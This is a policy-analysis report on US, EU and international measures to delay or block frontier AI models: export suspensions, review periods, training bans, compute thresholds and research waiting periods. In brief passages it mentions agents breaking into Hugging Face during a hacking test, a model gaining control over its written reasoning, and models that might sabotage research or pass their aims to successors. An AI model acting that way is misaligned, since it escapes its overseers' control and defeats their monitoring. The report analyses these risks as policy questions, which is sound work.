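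The 10% is a guess, and the short-term loss may have been smaller. Customers could still use Opus 4.8. Subscribers were to have Fable 5 at no extra charge until 22 June, according to Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*. Their use would therefore have brought in little additional money for more than half of the suspension. Those subscribers lost about 10 of the 13 promised days. After the relaunch, Anthropic let most of them use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July.

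Anthropic also sent senior technical staff to Washington to argue against the order, Fortune (2026) reported. It offered customers refunds until 20 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20* (2026). Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's prospectus lists the June controls among events that could seriously damage the company's reputation. The prospectus also warns of possible "material revenue losses", but from a different dispute, which began in February when the president told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models.

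Customers had to change their plans at short notice. TechRadar's *'Way out of line'* reports that Legion had been building Fable 5 into software for drafting and managing legal cases. Legion told the court that each day of the order disrupted its product and operations. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised other companies to consider checking the nationality of everyone who used AI through their accounts.

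Some of Anthropic's foreign employees could have helped fix the reported fault. Rozenshtein warned that barring them could be counterproductive, and that a lasting rule like this would make it very hard for US companies to recruit the foreign researchers they depend on.

The order made no exception for allies. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped to test Fable 5's safeguards before the release, but under the order Anthropic would have needed a licence to give it access again. Foreign partners in Project Glasswing waited longest to get Mythos 5 back, and Anthropic was still discussing the timing with the US government when the controls ended. American partners spent two weeks without a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, so the order also harmed security.

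| Who bore the cost | Documented loss | Dollar figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Sales of both models for 18 days, refunds, staff time, possible harm to its reputation | None published; about $150 million in margin if revenue would have risen 10% |
| Customers | Interrupted products, nationality checks, more blocked requests after the relaunch | None published |
| Anthropic's foreign staff | Access to Mythos 5 for 14 days and to Fable 5 for 18 | None published |
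| Allied governments and foreign partners | Access for testing and defence, in some cases for more than 18 days | None published |
| US cyber defenders | Access to Mythos 5 for at least 14 days | None published |

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the directive, President Trump had signed an order for a gentler process. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 60 days to design a classified test of how well AI models can hack. A model that scores above a threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director makes that decision after consulting CISA and White House advisers. The test covers only hacking, so the ability to help someone build a biological weapon would not qualify a model.

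Taking part is voluntary. A developer can ask whether a model it is building qualifies, and can then give the government up to 30 days' access before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The government helps choose those partners. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the review gives agencies time to study how people could use a model for attack or defence before the public gets it. It adds that the process could miss dangers if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow or if 30 days is too short.

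Nothing in the executive order's section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing, but Commerce used a different law to require a licence ten days after the order. In July, Kessler told Congress that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary route. Developers can still decline a review, but they know what happened to Fable 5.

### The restricted rollout of GPT-5.6

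OpenAI's GPT-5.6 was an early test of the voluntary approach. On 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released the model only to a small group of partners and told the government who they were. Mayer Brown reports, without naming the developer, that the company had shown the government the model's capabilities beforehand and limited the release at the government's request. The company called this a "short-term step" and expected wider availability in the coming weeks, and the general release followed in July.

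The restriction therefore lasted between five days and five weeks. For a model that would add $10 billion a year in revenue, a delay of that length would defer between $140 million and $960 million, less whatever the first partners paid. OpenAI kept selling its older models during the restriction and has not published its actual loss.

The GPT-5.6 case shows that the government could delay a release without a formal order. It is weaker evidence of whether developers would agree to a delay voluntarily, because OpenAI received the request during the Fable 5 suspension and may not have felt free to refuse.

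### How long a review should last

The length of the government's access was disputed from the start. BGR Group's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) reports that a May draft allowed up to 90 days and that some industry officials wanted 14. A later Senate proposal would have given the government access 45 days before release, but opponents blocked it on 29 September.

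The table applies these periods to the same $10 billion model. The amounts are upper limits because they assume the developer would otherwise have released the model on the first day of the review.

| Proposal | Government access | Revenue deferred, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Some industry officials | 14 days | $380 million |
| Executive Order 14409 | 30 days | $820 million |
| Senate proposal | 45 days | $1.2 billion |
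| Draft order of May 2026 | 90 days | $2.5 billion |

The executive order's 30 days end when trusted partners receive the model, so the public may wait much longer. If the Senate's 45 days had ended at the public release, the partners' early access could have fallen within them, and the total wait might have been no longer than under the order.

### Market restrictions in the European Union

Under Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model's availability in the EU, withdraw it or recall it. Before doing so, the Commission may discuss the problem with the developer and can make any fixes the developer promises binding. It has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

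A developer that disobeys can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide revenue in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's revenue in 2025 was $4.6 billion, according to figures thezvi quotes, so the maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. That is less than Anthropic earned in a day in the third quarter. The limit will be much higher in 2027 because it will be based on 2026 revenue.

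A European restriction would probably be easier to comply with than the June directive because it would apply to a market, and companies already know roughly where their customers are. Americans could keep using the model, although a developer that had to fix the same fault for all users might delay the model everywhere.

### Secret criteria and a single judge

Developers do not know exactly what makes a model "covered" under Executive Order 14409. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that developers have little ability to challenge a designation because the record is classified and the standard is undefined. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the advocacy group Protect Democracy sued for records of the review framework and received 132 pages in September, nearly all redacted. Deana El-Mallawany, the group's lead lawyer in the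 case, called such secrecy "fertile ground for corruption" and avoidable mistakes.

The government has good reason to classify the test itself. According to the House Republican Policy Committee (2026), advanced models can find unknown vulnerabilities and write working exploits with little human help. A realistic test of that ability may contain unrepaired flaws or reveal which attacks the government finds hardest to stop. Developers could also train their models on published questions, which would make the scores meaningless.

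The government could keep its test questions secret and still publish who decides, how long the decision may take and how a developer can appeal. It could also explain a decision privately to company staff with security clearances. Anthropic published its own description of the Fable 5 jailbreak, so keeping the general reason for that decision secret protected little.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it, with no outside expert to catch errors. The NSA does not set the standard alone, because the Treasury and CISA share responsibility for the test. But the NSA's director makes the final decision, and the order does not provide for an independent check.

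The federation proposes that government-funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards. These centres already have secure buildings and staff experienced in classified work, and they do not depend on AI companies for money. The federation accepts that this would take longer but considers the delay manageable. It also wants the government to publish criteria for choosing trusted partners. The choice matters commercially because a company with early access to a model can repair its systems or build products before its competitors.

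### The cost of not knowing when a hold will end

On 18 June, six days into the suspension, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick what would end it, when, and who in the administration would decide. Their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), also asked whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first. Anthropic's customers also lacked these answers, so they did not know whether to wait a few days or rebuild their products around another model.

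Uncertainty about the length of a hold has a cost separate from that of the delay itself. Suppose one rule holds every new model for exactly 30 days, while another holds nine models in ten for 15 days and the tenth for 165. The average delay is 30 days under both, so the developer of a model that earns $10 billion a year defers an average of $820 million in revenue under either rule. Customers can plan for a fixed 30-day wait, but under the second rule they risk a gap of more than five months, and some will sign with a rival as insurance. If customers worth 5% of the model's revenue leave for a year, the developer loses another $500 million because of the uncertainty alone.

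Investors face the same problem. After the suspension began, the forecasting company FutureSearch lowered its estimated chance that Anthropic would price its share offering before 21 May 2027 from about 88% to about 78%. It reasoned that Anthropic would have to explain to regulators and investors that the government could switch off its leading product at short notice. Anthropic went public in November, but during the suspension nobody could rule out a long delay.

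The uncertainty also spread to other companies and future models. David Linthicum, a cloud computing analyst, told Fortune (2026) that he expected Anthropic and the government to settle within 48 hours, which they did not, and then clash again six weeks later. He also predicted a "chilling effect" on research, and developers may become more cautious if a similar order could cost them billions. Some of that caution could be useful if it leads them to test their safeguards more thoroughly before release.

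A fixed deadline would remove much of the uncertainty without shortening the review. If the government had to either give reasons for an extension or allow the model's release after 30 days, customers could plan and officials would have time to test. But testers might run out of time, as AISI did with some of its work on Astra, and a dangerous model might be released as a result. An extension for a stated period would reduce that risk and still give customers a date to plan around.

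## Laws that would block or ban training

No government is publicly known to have used the law to stop a frontier training run. The Commerce Department's order of June 2026 took two finished models offline but did not restrict Anthropic's training. The closest existing measures are US export controls, which make training harder for Chinese companies without stopping any particular run. The US restricted sales of advanced chips to China in 2022 and barred sales through overseas affiliates in 2023. Many Chinese companies then rented computing power in Southeast Asia. In November 2026 the US government said data centres would need a licence to rent Chinese clients more than a set amount of computing power, according to The Korea Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* (2026). Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, described the short-term effect of the restrictions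 as a "total lockdown", but Alibaba said it was training its next Qwen models on its own chips.

Several proposals would go further. Some would prohibit all training above a certain size, while others would let an official act against one model.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, announced this bill on 3 September, the day OpenAI released Astra, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He and Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced it in the Senate and House as S. 5493 and H.R. 10538. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a process for reviewing models. The pause reportedly applies to training above 10^25 FLOP, although the sponsors' summary gives no figure.

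*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence in two ways. One covers any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The other covers a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The first definition is unusually wide, because the word normally means intelligence far beyond the human level. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra might qualify as artificial general intelligence, a term for AI of roughly human ability. A prosecutor could use a claim like that to argue that a model already on sale falls under the permanent ban.

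The new agency would be a cabinet department. According to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*, companies would need its authorisation to develop advanced models and its approval to deploy them, and it could order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet, modified or disabled. Company decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare with those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Prosecutors would have to prove recklessness beyond reasonable doubt, as in any US criminal case. A company could also forfeit the assets involved and lose its permission to operate, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The summary does not describe an appeal.

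The pause has no set end date and would last until the department was running and had finished its rules. Developers would face the same uncertainty that Anthropic's customers faced in June, but probably for years instead of weeks. The bill remains in committee.

Sanders has also proposed the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*, which would limit training more indirectly by halting the construction of new data centres until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Developers could keep training in existing data centres, so the moratorium would limit how large future runs become without stopping current ones.

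### Orders against a single model

In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill to let the government block the release of models it judged unsafe. *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports* (Stan, 2026) names the negotiators as John Thune, the majority leader; Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee; and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers would also have to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. The negotiators had not agreed on how much power the government would hold or who would run the safety tests, and they had published no text. As described, the power would cover only release, so a developer could finish training a model and use it internally while the court case continued.

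A House bill from Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require the most powerful models to have a "kill switch". It would also let the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) order a company to shut down or limit a model in an emergency, such as the company losing control of it. CISA, the cybersecurity agency within DHS, would decide which companies, models and incidents the law covers. If CISA included models still in training, DHS could stop a training run, but only after something had gone wrong.

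Companies that ignored a shutdown order could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The hypothetical model that adds $10 billion a year in revenue would bring in about $18 million a day in margin, so the maximum fine would barely remove the profit from defying the order. A model with a margin above $20 million a day would still be profitable after the fine.

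The FRONTIER Act, a House bill from Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte, also contains an emergency shutdown power. A new under secretary at the Commerce Department would enforce it. After a first look at the bill, thezvi worried in *AI #179 Part 2* that nothing would happen if that official was uninterested or not yet in place, because the bill would permanently prevent states from enforcing their own rules. The bill's full licensing scheme would apply only to companies with very large revenue and AI spending.

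An older Senate bill, S. 2938 of 2025, would ban the deployment of advanced AI systems that had not been through a federal testing programme. Violators would be fined at least $1 million for each day of violation, according to LegisLetter's *S. 2938*. Like the Senate draft, the bill restricts what a company does with a model after training.

Dario Amodei has proposed that the government be able to block training after a defined administrative process. A law based on this proposal would have to specify what evidence the agency needs, how long it may take to decide, and whether the developer can keep training in the meantime.

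| Proposal | Trigger | Who decides | Proof and appeal | Penalty | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Training above a threshold, reportedly 10^25 FLOP; any superintelligence | Congress sets the ban; a new department reviews models | Recklessness for prison terms; no appeal in the summary | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of authorisation; forfeiture | In committee |
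| Senate draft | Release of an advanced model judged unsafe | Undecided in September | Challenge in federal court | – | No text published by mid-September |
| Lieu–Moran bill | Emergency such as loss of control | DHS, under rules written by CISA | – | Up to $2 million a day without a kill switch; up to $20 million a day for defying an order | Introduced 23 July 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | Emergency | Under secretary at Commerce | – | – | Introduced July 2026 |
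| S. 2938 | Deployment without federal testing | Federal testing programme | – | At least $1 million a day | Introduced 2025 |

A dash means that the published summary or press account gives no detail.

The standard of proof matters most when an agency wants to stop a training run already under way. To enforce a compute threshold, the agency only has to show the size of the run, which it can calculate from the number of chips and how long they ran. To block a run because the model is dangerous, it needs evidence about abilities the model may not have yet, such as the control over its written reasoning that Astra gained during RL. The agency would have to rely on a forecast, and a court would have to decide how much evidence a forecast needs.

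### What 10^25 FLOP would catch

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, was probably already above the threshold. If the 25,000 chips in the leaked account were Nvidia A100s, a standard AI chip of the time, running them for 95 days at 35% utilisation would come to about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Many capable models took less compute to train. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates of about 4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, and 5 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120B, a freely downloadable OpenAI model.

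Current frontier runs are far larger. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, says in Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* that training Astra probably took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips. At the H800's speed and the utilisation range used earlier to price a run, 100,000 chips would perform between 1.6 × 10^26 and 5.4 × 10^26 FLOP in that time, or 16 to 54 times the threshold. The true figure may be higher because OpenAI probably used faster chips.

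| Model or run | Estimated training compute | Relative to 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 × 10^24 | 0.4 times |
| gpt-oss-120B | 5 × 10^24 | 0.5 times |
| GPT-4 | about 2 × 10^25 | 2 times |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.6 × 10^26 to 5.4 × 10^26, possibly more | 16 to 54 times |
| A run needing at least 200,000 chips | 10^27 | 100 times |

A cluster of 100,000 chips would pass 10^25 FLOP after three to eight days. At the rents used earlier, a 10^25 FLOP run costs between $12 million and $56 million, which many companies outside the frontier group can afford. The threshold would therefore stop the next generation of frontier models almost as soon as training began, along with much smaller projects by companies trying to catch up.

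A fixed threshold also becomes less strict as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. If that continued, a developer could legally train a model as capable as today's Astra under the 10^25 limit about two and a half to three and a half years from now. A ban would probably slow the improvement, because researchers test new methods in large experiments, but lawmakers would still have to lower the threshold from time to time or restrict the research too.

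The law must also define which computations to add together. A developer that could not start a large new run might instead keep training an existing model with RL, staying below the limit each time. To address this, Scher and colleagues' draft treaty sets a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on any further training of an older model. It also counts operations in a way that prevents developers from reducing the total by using lower-precision arithmetic.

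### A $3 billion run blocked halfway

Suppose a developer plans to spend $3 billion on computing over 150 days, or $20 million a day, and the government stops the run on day 75. By then the developer has spent $1.5 billion and has a saved copy of the half-trained model. Assume the finished model would add $10 billion a year in revenue at a 66% margin and sell for one year before a successor replaces it.

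If the block lasts 90 days and the developer can then resume, the $1.5 billion spent on the first half of the run is not lost. The block wastes $1.8 billion in computing if every chip sits idle, or $360 million if the developer finds full-value work for 80% of them. Releasing the model 90 days late also loses about $1.6 billion in margin. The developer might make up some of that time with a larger cluster, which would grow 41% in 90 days at the fourfold annual growth assumed earlier. The second half of the run would then take 53 days instead of 75, the release would be 68 days late, and the lost margin would fall to $1.2 billion. The total loss is between $1.6 billion and $3.4 billion.

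A permanent block costs much more if the developer cannot train a replacement. The developer loses $6.6 billion in margin but saves some of the $1.5 billion it had yet to spend. If 80% of the chips are used for other work, it saves $1.2 billion and its net loss is $5.4 billion. That figure excludes the $1.5 billion already spent, because the developer would have spent that money even without the block, and the lost margin would have paid it back.

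If the order forbids only that model and lets the developer start a different run immediately, the developer must repeat 75 days of work. That costs about $2.9 billion ($1.5 billion in computing and about $1.4 billion in delayed margin), which is less than the cost of a 90-day block with all the chips idle.

| Outcome | Computing wasted or repeated | Margin lost | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90-day block, 80% of chips reused, larger cluster afterwards | $360 million | $1.2 billion | $1.6 billion |
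| 90-day block, all chips idle | $1.8 billion | $1.6 billion | $3.4 billion |
| Permanent block, new run starts at once | $1.5 billion | $1.4 billion | $2.9 billion |
| Permanent block, no replacement, 80% of chips reused | $1.2 billion saved | $6.6 billion | $5.4 billion |

These are the developer's losses alone. Whether the government would owe the developer compensation is a constitutional question of its own.

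The amount of money a refusal wastes depends on when it comes. If the government had refused permission before the run began, the developer could have spent the first $1.5 billion on something else. Requiring authorisation in advance, as the Sanders–Casar bill does, therefore saves money for developers that are refused, but it delays every developer that is approved. It also makes officials decide before the model exists, when they have even less evidence about it.

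### A treaty against large training runs

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that believes superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. Their draft treaty is stricter than the bills in Congress. It would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP worldwide and require approval and monitoring for those between 10^22 and 10^24. Training DeepSeek-R1 or gpt-oss-120B would have been illegal under it. People could keep using existing models, and the treaty would make exceptions for specialised AI such as self-driving cars.

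The United States and China would lead the coalition. Both would have to agree to any major decision, and each could veto the technical body that runs the inspections. The head of that body could tighten a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the two governments approved it.

The treaty would require anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to keep the hardware in a monitored facility. Secret training below this limit would be slow. At 35% utilisation, 16 H100s would take about three weeks to reach 10^22 FLOP, where monitoring starts, but nearly six years to reach the banned level of 10^24. Inspectors would have physical access to larger clusters and check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. To find hidden clusters, governments would combine sales records, mandatory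 reporting, electricity use, satellite images, surprise inspections and tips from whistleblowers.

Limits on chips would not be enough if better methods kept reducing the computation required, so the treaty would also restrict research into more capable general AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research. Governments would interview them and protect whistleblowers, and approved training runs could use only methods on an agreed list. This part would be difficult to enforce because a few researchers are much easier to hide than a data centre.

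A country that violated the treaty would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, coalition members could take other measures to disrupt the project. The restrictions would stay in place until researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems, which could take decades.

### Chips that cannot train

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed a "hardwired pause", in which factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These chips can run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. The pause could last ten years or more.

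Training changes a model's weights but answering a question doesn't, so a chip can be built to run models without some of the operations that training needs. In a stricter version, the manufacturer builds the weights of an approved model into the circuits, so nobody can change them. Such chips already exist, but a developer that replaces its model every few months has little reason to buy them. Three of the researchers argue in Mint that a pause would make these chips more attractive, since each would stay useful for longer.

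The proposal relies on how few companies can make advanced chips. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits, and shipping each machine takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. ASML depends on a single German supplier, Zeiss, for mirrors. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors and that only three companies produce the fast memory they need. It concludes that nobody can build a secret factory for frontier AI chips today, because the work is too large and complex, and that governments could halt all production if they had to.

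According to *The Closing Window* (2026), tracking new chips is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Fithian expects tax records to help, because a business that buys $10 million of computers reports them to claim the deductions. That would work well for American companies but much less well for a foreign military programme, and the chips a government most needs to find may be the least documented.

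The researchers expect large-scale cheating to be visible. To go well beyond Astra, an evader would need to run hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years while pretending the chips were doing paid work for customers. Even 100,000 chips would draw roughly as much power as 100,000 American homes. Fithian also says all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI.

Better training methods could undermine this argument over a ten-year pause. If the computation needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years and two after ten. These figures are a worst case, because progress would probably slow a great deal without large experiments. The researchers accept that the pause could last only as long as efficiency gains allow. They also suggest internationally governed "scientific preserves", where training-capable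 chips could still run declared research, but discoveries made there could make cheating easier elsewhere.

Reinforcement learning may leave another gap, because a model in training spends much of its computing time attempting tasks, which is ordinary inference. An evader could generate those attempts on legal chips and use a smaller hidden cluster only to update the weights. This would be harder if the legal chips ran only approved models, because the attempts would have to come from a model that no longer matched the one in training.

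### The price of policing

The cost of inspection depends on the number of sites and how closely inspectors watch them. For example, monitoring 1,000 sites with ten inspectors each, at $300,000 a year per inspector, would cost $3 billion a year. That is less than a tenth of Anthropic's annual spending on computing at its third-quarter rate. The draft treaty would charge the running costs to the governments on its executive council, initially the United States and China. Intelligence work to find hidden sites would cost extra, as would equipment to check what each chip is doing, some of which is still in development.

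Inspection would also expose company secrets. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes letting American and Chinese inspectors into frontier AI companies, with broad physical access and permission to read internal messages, code and records of chip use. The inspectors could enforce detailed rules that can't be checked by counting chips, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves. But they would also see how a rival country's companies build their models. OpenAI, which keeps its Slack messages even from its own invited assessors, would presumably resist showing them to inspectors from China.

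Replacing the chips need not be expensive. If owners write off their chips over four years and factories switch to the replacements gradually, most training chips would be fully written off before anyone had to remove them. An immediate recall would cost far more. If the 100,000 chips priced earlier were new, recalling them would cost their owner up to $3.5 billion.

### Industries that would lose

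Investors expect chipmakers to lose from a slowdown. On 14 September, the first trading day after Amodei called for one, Nvidia's shares fell 3%, AMD's 4% and Intel's 6%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026). SoftBank, which owns part of OpenAI, fell 11%, though Altman had just said OpenAI would not list its shares that year. Amodei was asking for much less than a ban. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at the research firm SemiAnalysis, expected a pause to cause no "material slowdown" in growth because companies could still sell their current models.

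The two worldwide proposals would affect chipmakers differently. Under a hardwired pause, Nvidia would lose the market for training chips but could compete to supply inference-only ones. Memory makers and TSMC would still have customers. The draft treaty would let factories keep making general AI chips under supervision, but buyers would have less reason to replace their chips if models stopped improving. ASML and the companies that build data centres would probably lose sales under either plan, because much of the current construction is for future models.

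A law that blocks training could benefit developers that already have a leading model. The Berkeley researchers warn that these developers might become privileged monopolists unless governments regulate them. Smaller developers expect the same. David Bellamy of the UAE-backed Institute of Foundation Models, who puts his institute's model about six months behind the leaders, said that whoever has the strongest model would dominate the market in an industry-wide freeze, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). Nick Frosst of the Canadian company Cohere objected to a "privately coordinated slowdown" for similar reasons. A legal threshold could avoid part of this problem if it let smaller companies train up to the level of existing models, but 10^25 FLOP is too low for that.

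### Would a worldwide ban hold?

Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* notes that five countries had recognised nuclear weapons when the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty was ratified, and that four more have acquired them since. It credits American power with limiting the spread, because most US allies relied on American protection instead of building their own bombs. Scher and colleagues reply that the treaty is generally credited with keeping the number lower than it would have been. They admit that a similar record would not be good enough for superintelligence, since in their view one violation anywhere could be fatal. Their draft therefore obliges members to help stop non-members, or at least not to obstruct others who do.

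This obligation is the treaty's greatest political weakness. A government would have to accept possible sanctions or worse against a country that had never signed, based on intelligence about what its computers were doing. The Berkeley researchers study only the case where the United States and China both want to pause and each can check on the other. They argue that this would be a repeated game, in which a country that cheats gains now but loses the benefits of later cooperation. The argument is weaker if the winner of a secret race could gain a permanent advantage, because a cheater would then have little reason to care about later cooperation.

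Even if nobody cheats, an agreement can become less stable over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) examines Plan A, in which the AI Futures Project imagines the United States and China pausing at the level of top human experts from 2035 to 2040 while their stocks of chips keep growing. A country that began a secret advance near the end of the pause would have far more computing power than at the start, so it would get ahead faster and the other side would have less time to notice and react. The hardwired pause is better protected against this because the new chips could not train models.

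Unused chips could also cause trouble when a pause ends. The AI Futures Project warns that developers might then advance very quickly. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) uses a mathematical model to suggest that whether a pause lowers total risk depends on when it begins. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the accumulated risk while developers wait and reduces it by 0.201 afterwards. A pause beginning at about month 13 leaves the total unchanged, and a later one raises it because a more dangerous model is in use during the wait. The reduction assumes that rapid progress after the pause is not disproportionately dangerous. If it is, catching up could cancel the benefit.

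Critics also object that governments could use chip registers, inspections and lists of researchers to control their citizens. Scher and colleagues accept that danger but consider the alternative worse, because without these controls a handful of people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest limiting abuse through narrow legal powers, shared international control and transparency. It is doubtful how well these safeguards would work in China, which lacks independent courts and would be one of the treaty's two leading members.

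Political will may matter more than any of the technical problems. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that investors have already bet on speed, through commitments such as Anthropic's computing contracts, and that these investments will keep companies from slowing down. It also notes that the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into missile sites under a 1987 treaty. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher who helped write the hardwired pause proposal, told Nautilus that political willingness was possibly the hardest part, but that it could change within months if AI-enabled attacks crippled critical infrastructure. Governments would then have to act quickly, possibly before the inspection tools that both proposals rely on are ready.

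## Waiting periods and limits on research compute

Waiting periods and compute caps are milder restraints that would slow AI development without stopping any training run. A company under either one can keep its chips running and its products on sale, so the main drawback is slower research.

### Anthropic's 14-day experiment

Anthropic's 14-day waiting period applies to each new model more capable than its previous models. The exemption for safety work begins once Anthropic judges the model safe for internal use, according to Revistaeyn.com's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA* (2026). Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presents the rule as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. Anthropic may lengthen the wait.

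Without such a rule, a company can use a model to help build its successor as soon as training ends. METR found some evidence that this kind of help already speeds up progress. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on a set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before. METR thought that AI's contribution to research probably explained much of the acceleration, but was unsure how much. If the trend continues, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, and people will have less time to examine a model before it helps build the next one, though the waiting period guarantees them at least two weeks.

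Anthropic's researchers can keep using the previous model during those two weeks, so they lose only the improvement from one model to the next. That loss is small while models improve gradually, but it would grow if a new model could do research that the old one could not.

The exemption for safety work makes the rule harder to enforce. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety with capabilities, so someone has to read what the new model did and decide whether it counts as safety work. The exemption also leaves some of the danger in place. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability, and Anthropic's staff could presumably still run a similar test during the waiting period.

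### A legal wait of 60 to 90 days

Amodei wants Congress to require a longer wait. In a passage reproduced in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), he points out that AI companies have for years used models for routine research jobs, such as writing code to filter data. He considers it dangerous for a model to build its successor with no human intervention or understanding. It would be hard to draw a line between these extremes in a law that lists forbidden tasks. A waiting period avoids this problem by barring the newest models from all capabilities research for a while.

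The proposed law would start with a wait of 60 to 90 days for models with "significantly greater capabilities", and a qualified agency could extend that wait substantially. Safety work would again be exempt.

A 60-day wait could keep researchers permanently behind the latest model. Anthropic's releases in September and November 2026 came 48 days apart. If it kept finishing models at that interval, each one would have a successor before its wait ended, and customers could be using better models than Anthropic's own researchers. The AI Futures Project counts this lag as an advantage, because society would have time to respond to a model before it speeds up research. The lag would also delay when a model could sabotage AI research or train its successor to share its aims.

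The word "significantly" could weaken the law, because a developer might introduce improvements in steps too small to trigger the wait and end up with the same model that one large step would have produced. To prevent this, the law could compare each new model with the best one that has already completed its wait, instead of with the version just before it.

Members of the AI Futures Project want a longer waiting period, and the organisation first proposed nine months. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026) suggests six months, or a ban on using any model made after January 2026 for AI research. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that Greg Casar, who introduced the House bill to ban superintelligence, responded to Amodei's essay by repeating his call for a ban.

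### How much time each restraint gains

Lifland uses the AI Futures Project's mathematical model of AI progress to estimate how much these restraints would delay two milestones. The first is a Superhuman AI Researcher, which would match the best people at AI research and fully automate the field. The second is a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate nearly all white-collar work.

| Restraint | Main assumption | Delay to Superhuman AI Researcher | Delay to Top-Expert-Dominating AI |
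|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Other research continues | 2 to 3 days, for dangerous capabilities in general | Not estimated separately |
| 14-day wait | The rule stays in force throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait | The rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from helping with research to far exceeding human experts.

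Delaying one pretraining run has little effect in the model, probably because research for later AI systems continues. A run that starts in January can use better methods and more chips than one started the previous November. Lifland thinks the true delay is slightly longer than the model's estimate.

A waiting period affects every generation of models. It delays the Superhuman AI Researcher by roughly the length of the wait, and the Top-Expert-Dominating AI by nearly twice that. The likely reason is that AI does more of the research by the later stage, so having to use an older model slows the work more.

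All these figures are medians of wide ranges. Lifland calls his assumptions about the legal wait generous. Amodei proposed the wait only on 30 November, so a January start is very unlikely. The 14-day estimate is also optimistic, because Anthropic has not promised to keep its rule throughout takeoff.

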